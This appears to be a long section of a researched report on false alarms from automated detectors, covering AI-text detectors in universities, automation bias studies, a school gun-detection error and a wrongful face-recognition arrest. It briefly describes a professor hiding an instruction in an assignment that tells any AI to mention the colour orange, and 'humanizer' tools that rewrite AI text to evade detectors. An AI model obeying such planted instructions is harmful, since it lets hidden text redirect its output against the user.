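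Analysts' time may be a tighter limit than money. At half an hour each, the alarms would take about 50,000 hours to check, which is a year's work for 25 people. If the 10 million events all happened in one day, the company would need more than 6,000 analysts to check the alarms that day. The calculation also assumes that every check gives the right answer, but analysts who see almost nothing but false alarms may stop looking carefully.

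A second test that is easy to run can make the workload manageable. Suppose it has the same error rates as the detector, but its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. It would confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms and about 1,000 of the false ones, raising precision from 0.1% to about 9%. The second test's base rate is the detector's precision, which is much higher than the base rate the detector started with.

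*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly argues that acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers, but that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time" policies as a compromise.

All of this assumes that a false alarm only wastes the time it takes to check. Acting on a false alarm can do more harm, as when a filter deletes a legitimate message or a university wrongly accuses a student of using a chatbot. If acting on a false alarm is 999 times as bad as missing a real target, it makes sense to act only when the probability of a real target is above 99.9%. Sahami and colleagues chose this threshold for their spam filter, but it protects users only if the filter's scores are calibrated for the mail they receive.

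## How reliable are detectors of AI-written text?

When a detector flags an essay as AI-written, the teacher usually has no way to confirm it. Plagiarism software displays the existing passage that an essay matches, so anyone can compare the two, but a detector of AI-written text has no original to display. The University of Oxford points out that nobody can verify whether a detector's verdicts on real student work are correct.

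Many teachers use these detectors anyway. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* cites a poll in which 43% of US teachers of grades 6–12 said they had used one in the 2024–25 school year. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism checks and AI detection, licenses its software to more than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students, according to Undark (2025). Over-trust means relying on a detector more than its accuracy justifies, and it probably affects the most people in education.

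### Predictable words and learned styles

One way to detect AI-written text is to measure how predictable it is. A language model goes through the text and estimates, at each point, how probable each possible next word is. Perplexity measures how badly it predicted the words that actually came:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of words and *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, based on the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, and if every word had 1 in 50, it is 50. Chatbots tend to choose words that a language model considers probable, so their text usually has low perplexity. Many early detectors also used "burstiness". *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, a page by Pangram, which sells a detector with a rival design, defines burstiness as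 the change in perplexity over the course of a document.

But people can write predictably too. Suppose a detector flags every essay with a perplexity below 20, and that chatbot essays score about 10 and most students' essays about 50. A student who is still learning English might score 15 because she keeps to words and sentence patterns she is sure of, and the detector would flag her essay. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) makes the same point about careful writers working in a second language. Detectors can also flag formulaic prose, such as the methods section of a lab report. Some have flagged the US Declaration of Independence, probably because it appears so often in language models' training data that they can predict almost every word.

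The other design is a classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts, like most of the detectors described so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, describes Pangram and Originality.ai as classifiers and GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram says it also uses "hard-negative mining", in which developers look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and train it again on those. This can teach a classifier that some predictable essays are human, which a perplexity threshold can't learn.

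A classifier still learns the style of the chatbots in its training data, and other models may write differently. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, mentions evidence that Pangram can miss text from base models, which are language models that have not yet been fine-tuned to behave as assistants. Some researchers think the familiar habits of chatbot prose come from the preferences of the people who rate answers during fine-tuning. If so, a classifier that looks for those habits can miss text from a base model, which never acquires them.

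### The early record

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discontinued its own classifier in July 2023. According to gentic.news, the company acknowledged that it was "not fully reliable". In the same year, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues, members of the European Network for Academic Integrity, published a test of several detectors. None reached 80% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that universities should not use them.

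In the best-known study, also from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford gave seven detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-written. The figure for native speakers was 5.1%, according to Gadget's *SA universities turning off ‘AI polygraph’*. The native speakers were American pupils whose essays were not written for the same exam, so language may not explain the whole gap, but detectors that measure predictability would be expected to flag non-native speakers more often.

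News articles still quote this study, often without giving its date, as in Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*. The study measured the 61% on detectors available within months of ChatGPT's release, not on the ones universities could buy in 2026.

Detector makers reported much better figures than independent testers did. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported the company's claim that its detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of documents, counting only those it scored as more than 20% AI-written. Turnitin had checked this on 800,000 pieces of academic writing written before ChatGPT's release. According to Axios' *Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers* (2024), a University of Pennsylvania team then built a public test called RAID and found many companies' claims "too good to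 be true".

### Newer detectors on unedited text

The leading products have done much better in independent tests since 2025. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write a matching passage for each. At a detection threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. An open-source classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a much older model, flagged 95%.

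The commercial detectors differed more in how much AI-written text they missed. At the same threshold, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, while GPTZero missed 2.9% and Pangram 2.2%. Jabarian and Imas cut Originality.ai's misses to a few percent by choosing the best threshold for each kind of text, but they chose it using the same labelled passages they tested on, and a teacher has no labelled essays for choosing a threshold.

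Epoch AI used newer language models and harder material. Its human passages were written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three models generated passages on similar subjects, once from a prompt of a few words and once from a prompt containing five passages by an author and an instruction to imitate the style.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
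| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI passages missed, simple prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

GPTZero, which relies on perplexity, did about as well as Pangram, so relying on perplexity doesn't necessarily make a detector prone to false alarms. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction.

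Professional authors aren't students, though, and neither test looked at people writing in a second language. The best evidence on both groups is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). The researchers ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT and three after. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the earlier cycles. The researchers also found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others.

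This is an improvement on 2023, but it may not extend to every student. People who apply to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many undergraduates. Isley and colleagues also counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero classified it that way with high confidence, and a teacher might act on a weaker result. GPTZero gave them free access to its software, although they got similar results with Pangram.

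Not all commercial detectors are this good. In *Watching the detectors* (2026), Traynor and colleagues at the University of Florida tested five popular ones on about 6,000 papers submitted to security conferences before ChatGPT, and on versions of those papers written by language models. Two of the five did well, but across all five, false-positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and the share of AI text missed ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%.

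A single detector's measured error rate varies widely depending on who tests it and on which texts. GPTZero flagged no human passages in Epoch AI's test, none of 200 in a small check in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), and 0.7% in Jabarian and Imas's test. Pangram, a competitor, puts the figure at 2% in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, and a 2025 study mentioned by Qazinform found about 16% on human-written essays. The versions, thresholds and texts differed, so these results don't contradict one another, but a university can't assume that any one of them applies to its own students.

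Summaries of the field are mixed. According to Qazinform, a *Nature* analysis shows that detectors remain unreliable. Nature's *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* (2026), published in August, describes a new kind of software that is said to be highly accurate. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports that a review of 90 studies, published in *Discover Education* in October 2026, found false accusations, problems with language differences, and large disagreements between detectors. The review covers studies from 2020 to 2026, so some of its evidence must concern tools no longer in use.

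### One false flag in 24,000

Pangram makes the strongest claim. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that the company's latest version, Pangram 4, wrongly flags 0.0041% of human documents, or about one in 24,000, and catches 99.66% of AI text. These numbers come from Pangram's own benchmarks. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, adds that the headline rate applies to long English texts in full sentences and that the detector misses 5.3% of AI text in Urdu. According to the same review, no outsider had tested Pangram 4 as of early August. Epoch AI's results are for an earlier version.

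The independent tests are consistent with a false-positive rate of one in 24,000, but they are far too small to confirm it. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* independent human texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is one in 660 for Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 passages and one in 165 for Epoch AI's 495. Epoch AI's limit should be somewhat higher, because each author supplied five passages and so the passages aren't fully independent. Confirming a rate of one in 24,000 would require at least 72,000 human texts with no false positives.

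Testers use writing from before ChatGPT to be sure that it is human. But students in 2026 have spent years reading chatbot prose and may have picked up some of its phrases. The Reuters Institute lists natural shifts in human language among the weaknesses of detectors. A larger sample of older writing would not show how often detectors wrongly flag people who write like this. That rate is hard to measure because nobody can be certain that a recent essay is entirely human unless they watched the student write it.

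### Text that somebody has changed

The misses in Epoch AI's table rose sharply when the models imitated an author. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with Pangram missing 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author's style. In the University of Florida's test, the detectors became much less reliable when the researchers asked the language model to use more complex vocabulary. A language model wrote the text in both tests, so the detectors must have relied partly on how ordinary the words were.

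Students can also buy "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through one called StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed around half or more in most categories, and Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts. However, Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-founded a publication about digital deception, noticed that Pangram struggled with text that rhymed, repeated itself or used archaic language. He wrote 588 AI samples with those features, and Pangram labelled 86% of them human. This shows that a determined person can beat the detector, but few students hand in essays like that, so the figure doesn't measure how often students succeed.

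A good detector is most likely to catch students who make no effort to disguise a chatbot's work, so a clean result is weak evidence of honesty.

Honest writers change their text as well, often with software. An October 2026 conference paper used 13 detectors to compare 135,389 pairs of academic documents, before and after professional English editing. MercoPress reports that some detectors gave higher AI scores after the editing and others gave lower ones. In an earlier test of 192 texts, Originality.ai had an overall accuracy of 69% and Turnitin 61%. Some of those texts mixed human and machine writing, and these were particularly difficult to classify, partly because the right answer is unclear. If a student writes an essay and a program then corrects its grammar, a detector that labels the essay "AI" may have correctly picked up the program's changes, but the label doesn't show whether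 the student broke a rule.

### What happened to students

Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, got a zero for a paper that a detector had flagged in October 2023. She said she had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant that the university recommended. The misconduct process and her appeals took six months, and she lost a scholarship because of her lower grades.

At Australian Catholic University, another student also waited six months before the university cleared her. Boing Boing's *A university decided to use an AI detector to detect AI cheating* (2025) reports that the university withheld her transcripts in the meantime and that she missed out on a graduate job. The university had asked her to explain why the detector might have flagged her work, which a student who wrote her own essay can't know. According to documents obtained by the broadcaster ABC, the university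 regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone.

Detectors can affect people who never face an accusation. Lauren Jager, a chemistry student in Idaho, learned that some PhD programmes planned to screen personal statements. Several online detectors rated hers as almost entirely AI-generated, although she had written it without AI. She rewrote it in a less polished style until the scores fell.

Courts have begun to hear disputes over detector results. Turnitin scored an essay by a student at Adelphi University in New York as "100 per cent" AI-generated, while two other detectors classified it as entirely human-written. In January 2026, a New York court annulled the finding against him and ordered the university to remove it from his record, as Tan and Cheong describe in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary*. The court cited problems with the basis of the university's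 decision and with the appeal process, and did not need to decide how accurate detectors are in general.

### Universities that switched detection off

Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, and calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Australian Catholic University began turning the detector off in March 2025, and the University of Waterloo announced in *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) that it would stop using it that September. Yale's teaching centre doesn't endorse detection software, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026).

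Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to instructors, vice provost Davis (2026) wrote that the university had run 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024, and that at a false-positive rate of 1% it had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly. News reports have repeated this number, which is an estimate, not a count of confirmed errors. Davis multiplied the number of assessments by a rate from Turnitin's claim of 1–2%, which he called disputed. At the 0.51% that Turnitin has since reported, according to Pangram, the estimate would be about 760. The calculation also treats every assessment as human-written, so the true number would be lower if many students had used chatbots.

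The estimate also does not give the share of flags that were false, which depends on the base rate (the proportion of assessments that are AI-written) as well. If a detector catches 80% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one flag in ten is false when 10% of assessments are AI-written, and nearly four in ten are false when 2% are.

The memo also reports that between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's result. Some of those students may have used AI, since the boards found only that there wasn't enough proof. Still, instructors brought formal charges based on a score alone, which even Turnitin advises against.

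Some teachers wanted more say in the decision. The Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* recorded that the software had disappeared mid-semester with very little warning. Universities are still under pressure to catch AI use. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence vs. Universities* (2026) reported that in November 2026 England's university regulator warned that it could penalise universities that fail to assess students reliably.

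### Using a detector as one piece of evidence

Teachers still suspect students when a detector is switched off. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied used no detection software, yet it admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than similar applicants without them, by an estimated 1.5 percentage points for each such essay. Hidden differences between the applicants could explain some of this gap. But in an experiment, the office's staff also gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, and applicants can't appeal against a suspicion that staff keep private.

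Those hunches were not very accurate. When staff rated how likely each essay was to be AI-written, they ranked an AI essay above a human one about 70% of the time. About a third of the essays they leaned towards calling AI-written were human according to GPTZero. The experiment had no other record of who wrote each essay, so it can't show that GPTZero was right where it disagreed with the staff. But other tests have found low error rates for good detectors, so a good detector is probably more accurate than most readers, and a low score could protect a student whose teacher is suspicious.

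Detectors may also be useful for measuring AI use across thousands of texts, where a few errors don't harm anyone's career. Mantzarlis considers Pangram fairly solid for this but is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. Traynor, however, says current tools can't measure how much academic writing is AI-generated. His objection is strong when the detector hasn't been checked, but weaker against Isley and colleagues' estimate that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, because the same detector had flagged almost nobody at the same programme before ChatGPT. If anything, their figure is probably too low, because detectors miss some AI-written text.

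In Do's view, a score on an individual essay can justify a closer look but never a verdict. The closer look has to bring in other kinds of evidence, such as drafts, version history, the student's earlier work, or a conversation about the argument. Timothy Paustian, a biology professor in Wisconsin, caught 60 of 350 students by hiding an instruction in an assignment that told any AI to mention the colour orange, according to The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors*, although newer chatbots ignore such traps.

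A second detector may react to the same plain style as the first, and a teacher who suspected the essay because it read like a chatbot's may be reacting to that style too. Asking the student to explain a paragraph gives the teacher new evidence.

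## Why do people trust a detector more than its record warrants?

Instructors at Washington State University brought misconduct charges based only on a detector's score. Psychologists had studied this kind of mistake for decades before chatbots existed, mostly in pilots and industrial plant operators. Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary in their 1997 article *Humans and Automation*, where they called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". They wrote that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which occur because the people who set an alarm's threshold often ignore the base rate.

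People who misuse a detector can make two kinds of error, and the term automation bias covers both. They make an error of commission when they act on a false alarm, and an error of omission when they miss a target because no alarm sounded. Complacency, a related term, means checking a machine less carefully than its reliability justifies. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on automation bias and complacency. They found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, and that both experts and beginners are prone to it.

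Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in 1999. Students in a simulated flying task had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Some had an automated aid that announced the events and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always correct.

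### How a good record misleads

Suppose a detector is right on 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and that one case in 20 is hard. Someone who uses it for 100 cases will see about three mistakes and conclude, correctly, that it is right about 97% of the time. But only five of those cases were hard, too few to show that the detector is right on only 60% of them. On the next hard case, the user will probably trust the detector as if it were 97% reliable. The user is also most likely to need help on a hard case, since almost anyone can judge the easy ones. In practice, feedback is often worse, because users may never find out about misses, as with the ageing Android detector.

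People watch an automatic system less closely when it performs steadily. In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers noticed about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed about four fifths. Volunteers who only had to watch the system noticed nearly all the failures, so the failures were visible, and the others missed them because of how they divided their attention.

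People become more careful once they have seen a machine fail, so an average over many failures can hide their earlier over-trust. Some researchers therefore concentrate on the first mistake after a long correct run. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice at that point.

### Wrong advice and expert judgement

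Expertise only partly protects people from over-trusting a detector. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated about 20% correctly and very experienced ones about 45%.

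A randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that included checking its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others.

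Both studies compared wrong advice with correct advice, so they don't show how the doctors would have done without advice. The trial was also small. Still, the doctors had the training and information to reject the errors, and they knew the model could be wrong.

### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used a standardised difference, which is roughly

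$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score together}-\text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when they judge an alarm.

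The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine. They describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

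| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

It is tempting to read the negative average as proof of over-trust, but someone who always obeyed the AI would score exactly what the AI scores. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person spoils a share *u* of its right answers and corrects a share *k* of its wrong ones, then

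$$\text{accuracy together}=a-a\,u+(1-a)\,k$$

People working with the AI do worse than the AI alone only when they change more of its right answers to wrong ones than they correct. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled four more answers per 100 than they corrected. With the birds, they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100. The losses show that people often can't tell good advice from bad. Because they reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones, telling them to trust the AI less in general wouldn't solve the problem.

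Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small, but the agreement with the earlier analysis is somewhat reassuring.

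### Explanations and confidence scores

In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence, which should help them decide when to trust it, made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This result was exploratory and doesn't show that explanations reduce over-trust, because an explanation that makes people follow a good AI more often will raise their average score even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

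Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to accept an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was right. LIME's explanations did help students to distrust a classifier that relied on snow, but those students were judging the classifier as a whole. An explanation of one alarm usually lists features that sound suspicious, and the reader may have no way to tell whether those features matter in that case.

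Confidence scores have done slightly better. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that showing people the scores helped them follow the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But people's final decisions were no more accurate, partly because they had little knowledge of their own to add when the AI's confidence was low. And the scores help only if they are calibrated for the cases at hand.

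Making people think before they see an AI's answer seems to reduce over-reliance more than simply showing them an explanation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found this in 2021, when they tested designs that asked people to decide first or to wait before seeing the AI's suggestion. But people disliked the designs that helped most, so an organisation that lets staff choose their own settings may end up with a less effective design.

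### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a detector wrongly identified one of them as a gunman. Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos while waiting for a lift home from football practice. The detector, made by Omnilert, searches pictures from the district's security cameras for guns.

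People checked the alert at several points, starting with Omnilert's own staff. A company spokesman told The Banner that the image closely resembled someone holding a gun, so staff approved it and sent it to the district (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). Allen, who later saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. According to the students' legal complaint, reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%.

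Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police officer had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol car arrived at 7:23.

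The second check had worked, but the principal didn't know about it. The Banner quotes a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, which found that fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. She told them she noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

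The police were the last people who could have caught the mistake. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the lawsuit claims that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on that claim.

Automation bias explains only part of this. Omnilert's reviewers looked at a picture that a machine had already flagged as a gun, which may have made them more likely to see one, but the company maintained afterwards that most people would still see a gun. The principal seems to have trusted an alert she thought was still active. If so, calling the police could have been reasonable, because people could die if a real gun went unreported. Under the district's rules, however, she received alerts only for information, and the central safety office decided whether to call the police. The system sent her the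 picture directly, which let her bypass that office.

The district's past alerts gave little reason to expect a gun. The Inspector General found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes this as 99% false positives, which goes slightly further than the finding, since an alert might correctly identify a gun that needs no police response. But if ratings of 90% were typical of these alerts, the ratings were badly calibrated.

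The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day in the county. Different accounts give figures of 7,000 to 9,500 cameras, which would mean about one false alarm per camera every two years. Each camera could therefore seem extremely reliable, even with that many false alarms across the district.

Officials initially defended the system. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quoted the superintendent as saying it did what it was supposed to do, because people have to verify each alert. The district retrained administrators and police in November 2025 and accepted the Inspector General's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The investigators found no bias in the software, but they could not confirm that staff had received the original training because the district supplied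 no attendance records.

In November 2026, the four students, who are all Black, sued the district, the police and Omnilert. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that they want a court to stop the district from using the system until it improves its training and procedures. Omnilert apologised and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

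### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

After a face-recognition search, police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit. *The New York Times* first reported the case in June 2020. In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The following March, the Michigan State Police compared a blurred picture from the shop's camera with a large database that included driving-licence photographs. The search produced a ranked list of possible matches. Williams's old licence photograph was ninth, according to evidence from his later lawsuit. A human examiner picked it as the likely match.

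The examiner's report described the match as a lead and not grounds for arrest. Detroit police should have looked for other evidence, such as where Williams had been that day. Instead, they put his photograph in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had seen the thief only in the same video. She chose Williams, and the police treated this as confirmation.

Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the shop's picture next to his face to show that he was a different man. Prosecutors dropped the case. In June 2024, the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on face recognition. It also agreed not to build a photo line-up from a face-recognition match without other evidence linking the person to the crime.

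The rule about line-ups addresses the step where the human check failed. Suppose one photograph in a million looks enough like the thief to fool someone who has seen only a blurred video. A database of 40 million photographs then contains about 40 innocent people who could fool a witness, and the software is designed to find them. If one of them is placed in a line-up with five people chosen another way, the witness will almost certainly pick that person. The contractor's choice therefore added hardly any evidence, although it seemed independent.

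Williams's phone records or a witness who had met the thief could have contradicted the match. An investigator who believes the computer has found the right man can easily fail to seek such evidence. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition match, and found that officers had often skipped basic checks, such as confirming alibis.

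### When people stop believing alarms

Too many false alarms can have the opposite effect. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* describes scanners made by another company, Evolv, at the entrances of 27 high schools in Baltimore City. Students pass through them about 14,000 times each morning and set off an alert around 30% of the time, nearly always with something like a laptop or a drink can. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or some 750,000 in a 180-day school year. The scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year, though officials think they deter students from bringing them. A guard who has searched thousands of bags without finding a weapon has little reason to search the next one carefully.

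People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A person who reviews alarms from a low-precision detector has a similar task, because few of the alarms are real.

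Security analysts spend their days investigating alarms about possible attacks on computer networks. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 for a 2022 study called *99% False Positives*. The figure in the title reflects how analysts described their work and isn't a measured error rate. Analysts found checking alarms tedious and said it could lead to burnout and make them less sensitive to real threats.

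Many of the alarms that analysts called false were correct reports of harmless activity, which the researchers call "benign triggers". For example, a tool might correctly report that someone copied thousands of files at midnight, when the person was an administrator making a backup. This is an example of Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap. A more accurate detector of unusual copying would raise the same alarm, and the analyst would still need to know about the backup. The analysts therefore wanted alarms to include context about the organisation, as well as reasons they could check.

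In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Jaron Mink and colleagues asked 18 security practitioners about learned tools. Most wanted to use such tools alongside hand-written rules. The practitioners found the output of learned detectors hard to reason about, but rules weren't always easier, since a rule someone else wrote years ago can also be obscure. They saw some value in explanations, but existing methods often didn't fit the work they had to do next. For example, an analyst can't tell from a list of the features that raised a score which machine to disconnect or whether to wake a colleague.

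Both studies are small and rely on what people said about their work, so they can't show how often analysts ignore real attacks. They do show why analysts can distrust a tool without being prejudiced against machines. An analyst who ignores a tool that has been wrong 500 times in a row may be judging it accurately, but risks also ignoring the one alarm with strong evidence.

### What a human in the loop can guarantee

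Organisations often respond to worries about false alarms by saying they have a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the machine's output before anyone acts on it. A good reviewer can filter out most false alarms. Suppose a district gets 1,000 gun alerts, 5 of them real, and its reviewers judge 99% of both real and false alerts correctly. They will pass on about 5 real alerts and 10 false ones. Review raises the share of real alerts from 0.5% to about a third, but the police will still respond to about twice as many harmless students as armed ones.

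The calculation assumes that the reviewers are equally careful with every alert, that they can see the evidence they need, and that nobody acts on an alert without them. At Kenwood, the designated reviewers made the right decision, but others acted without them. In Detroit, people reviewed the match at each stage, but none of them had evidence that could have exposed the error.

Reviewing alarms cannot catch targets that raise no alarm. Omnilert's system was also in use at Antioch High School in Nashville. It failed to detect a gun there before a fatal shooting in January 2025, so reviewers had no alert to verify.

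An organisation can test its reviewers on cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and recording whether the screener notices. A school district could send its reviewers old false alarms and staged pictures of guns, and a security team could mix simulated attacks into the day's alarms. The tests would have to follow each decision through to the people who act on it, because the Kenwood reviewers would have scored perfectly on a test of their decisions alone.

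## What do makers and practitioners tell users about the limits, and does it help?

Few people who use a detector can test it themselves, so they depend on what others tell them about its mistakes. Someone who receives an alarm needs to know how often such alarms are correct, which cases nobody has tested, and what to do next. The statements users usually get cover only part of this.

| Statement | Error rates | How common real targets are | Untested cases | What to do after an alarm |
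|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | One flattering figure | No | No | No |
| Practitioner's warning | Made-up examples | Yes, in the examples | In general terms | Rarely |
| Vendor's small print | Sometimes | No | Some | Yes |
| Model card | Yes, often by group | Rarely | Yes, if the maker fills in that part | Rarely |

### Warnings from people who sell security tools

Belak, whose employer Sysdig sells cloud security software, wrote one of the plainest warnings. She gives the example of a detector that labels something "80% cat" and asks whether that is cat enough. She also warns that learned detectors miss some malware that signatures catch, and that they work best when the threat is narrow and the environment stable. Her readers learn to be careful, but she gives no error rates for any product, so they can't tell which tools need the most care.

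Other companies have calculated how many false alarms a detector would raise. ForAllSecure's *Why I'm Not Sold On Machine Learning In Autonomous Security* considers a detector advertised as 99% accurate on a network where one event in a million is a real intrusion. The detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. By the post's rule of thumb, an analyst can handle ten events an hour, so finding one intrusion would take about 1,000 hours. Elastic's *Beyond The Math*, first published by the security company Endgame, makes the same point using a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a billion events a day.

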